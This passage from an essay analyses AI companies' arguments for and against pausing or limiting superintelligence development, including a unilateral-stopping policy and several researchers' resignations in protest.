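A company that builds superintelligence only because others will should welcome a ban that reliably stopped everyone. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the companies' position this way, calling it "not hypocrisy but a trap". In the first table, a ban that worked would move both players to the outcome they like best.

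Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and people can build it safely. A ban that really covered every country would remove only the first of these reasons. He would apparently most like everyone to build slowly, so he is not trapped into building against his wishes.

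Amodei's position is consistent, but it depends less than it seems to on the premise that someone will build superintelligence anyway. It depends mostly on his belief that safe superintelligence is achievable in time. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise would be more credible if a public test, agreed in advance and judged by outsiders, defined what would change the company's mind. Hubinger's remark doesn't contradict Amodei, since a problem can be solvable before anyone has a plan for solving it, but it does suggest that such a test would be hard to pass at present.

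OpenAI's position is closer to a conditional ban. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and they would require companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

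Someone who supports the 2025 statement could accept most of this but would also want public support first, whereas OpenAI wants to keep building smarter AI up to each limit. How much the limits restrict companies depends largely on where the first one is set and who judges the proof. If the companies decide both, the limits may never stop them from doing anything they had planned.

### Stopping alone

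Some people, including Häggström, think a company should stop even if nobody else does. This policy is called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Häggström holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, without waiting for guarantees from competitors. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended the policy against Scott Alexander.

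The first table supports this policy more than one might expect. If B is already building, A gets 48 by racing and 40 by stopping alone, but 100 if its example persuades B to stop too. Stopping is therefore the better choice for A if it has more than about a 13% chance of persuading B. B has a reason to follow, since it would also rather hold back once A has.

But there are more than two builders. If one company stopped and five rivals each had a 60% chance of following, the chance that all five would follow is only about 8%. The more companies there are at the frontier, the less one of them can achieve by stopping and the more they need a law. A company might still stop to delay superintelligence, or because its researchers refuse to work on something they think may kill everyone.

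Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said their safety work could not withstand competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake, and that private companies should not be making such a decision by themselves. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

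Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon denied his warning was a marketing stunt. He left two months before his stock options would have vested, which makes it less likely that he was only advertising his employer.

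Others had left before him. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and said he consoled himself with the usual excuse that someone else would have done his work if he hadn't. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, and later led the team behind *AI 2027*. Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned the same year because he thought the company had put products ahead of safety. He still accepted the builders' argument, and joined Anthropic.

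Hubinger and Coxon agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. Hubinger can point out that Anthropic would have replaced him with someone who worried less if he had left. That argument is better for alignment researchers than for people like Coxon who make the models more capable, because the company loses some speed but no safety work when a capabilities researcher leaves.

Coxon's resignation also casts doubt on the premise that influence requires being at the frontier. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Amodei published his first pacing essay four days later. Amodei gave other reasons for the essay, and Coxon had an audience partly because he had worked at the frontier, but Coxon had more influence in the week he left than in the three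 years before. Amodei's account of recruitment also supports this view. He says companies change their behaviour when candidates explain why they chose a rival. If so, companies should also take notice when candidates explain why they won't work for any of them.
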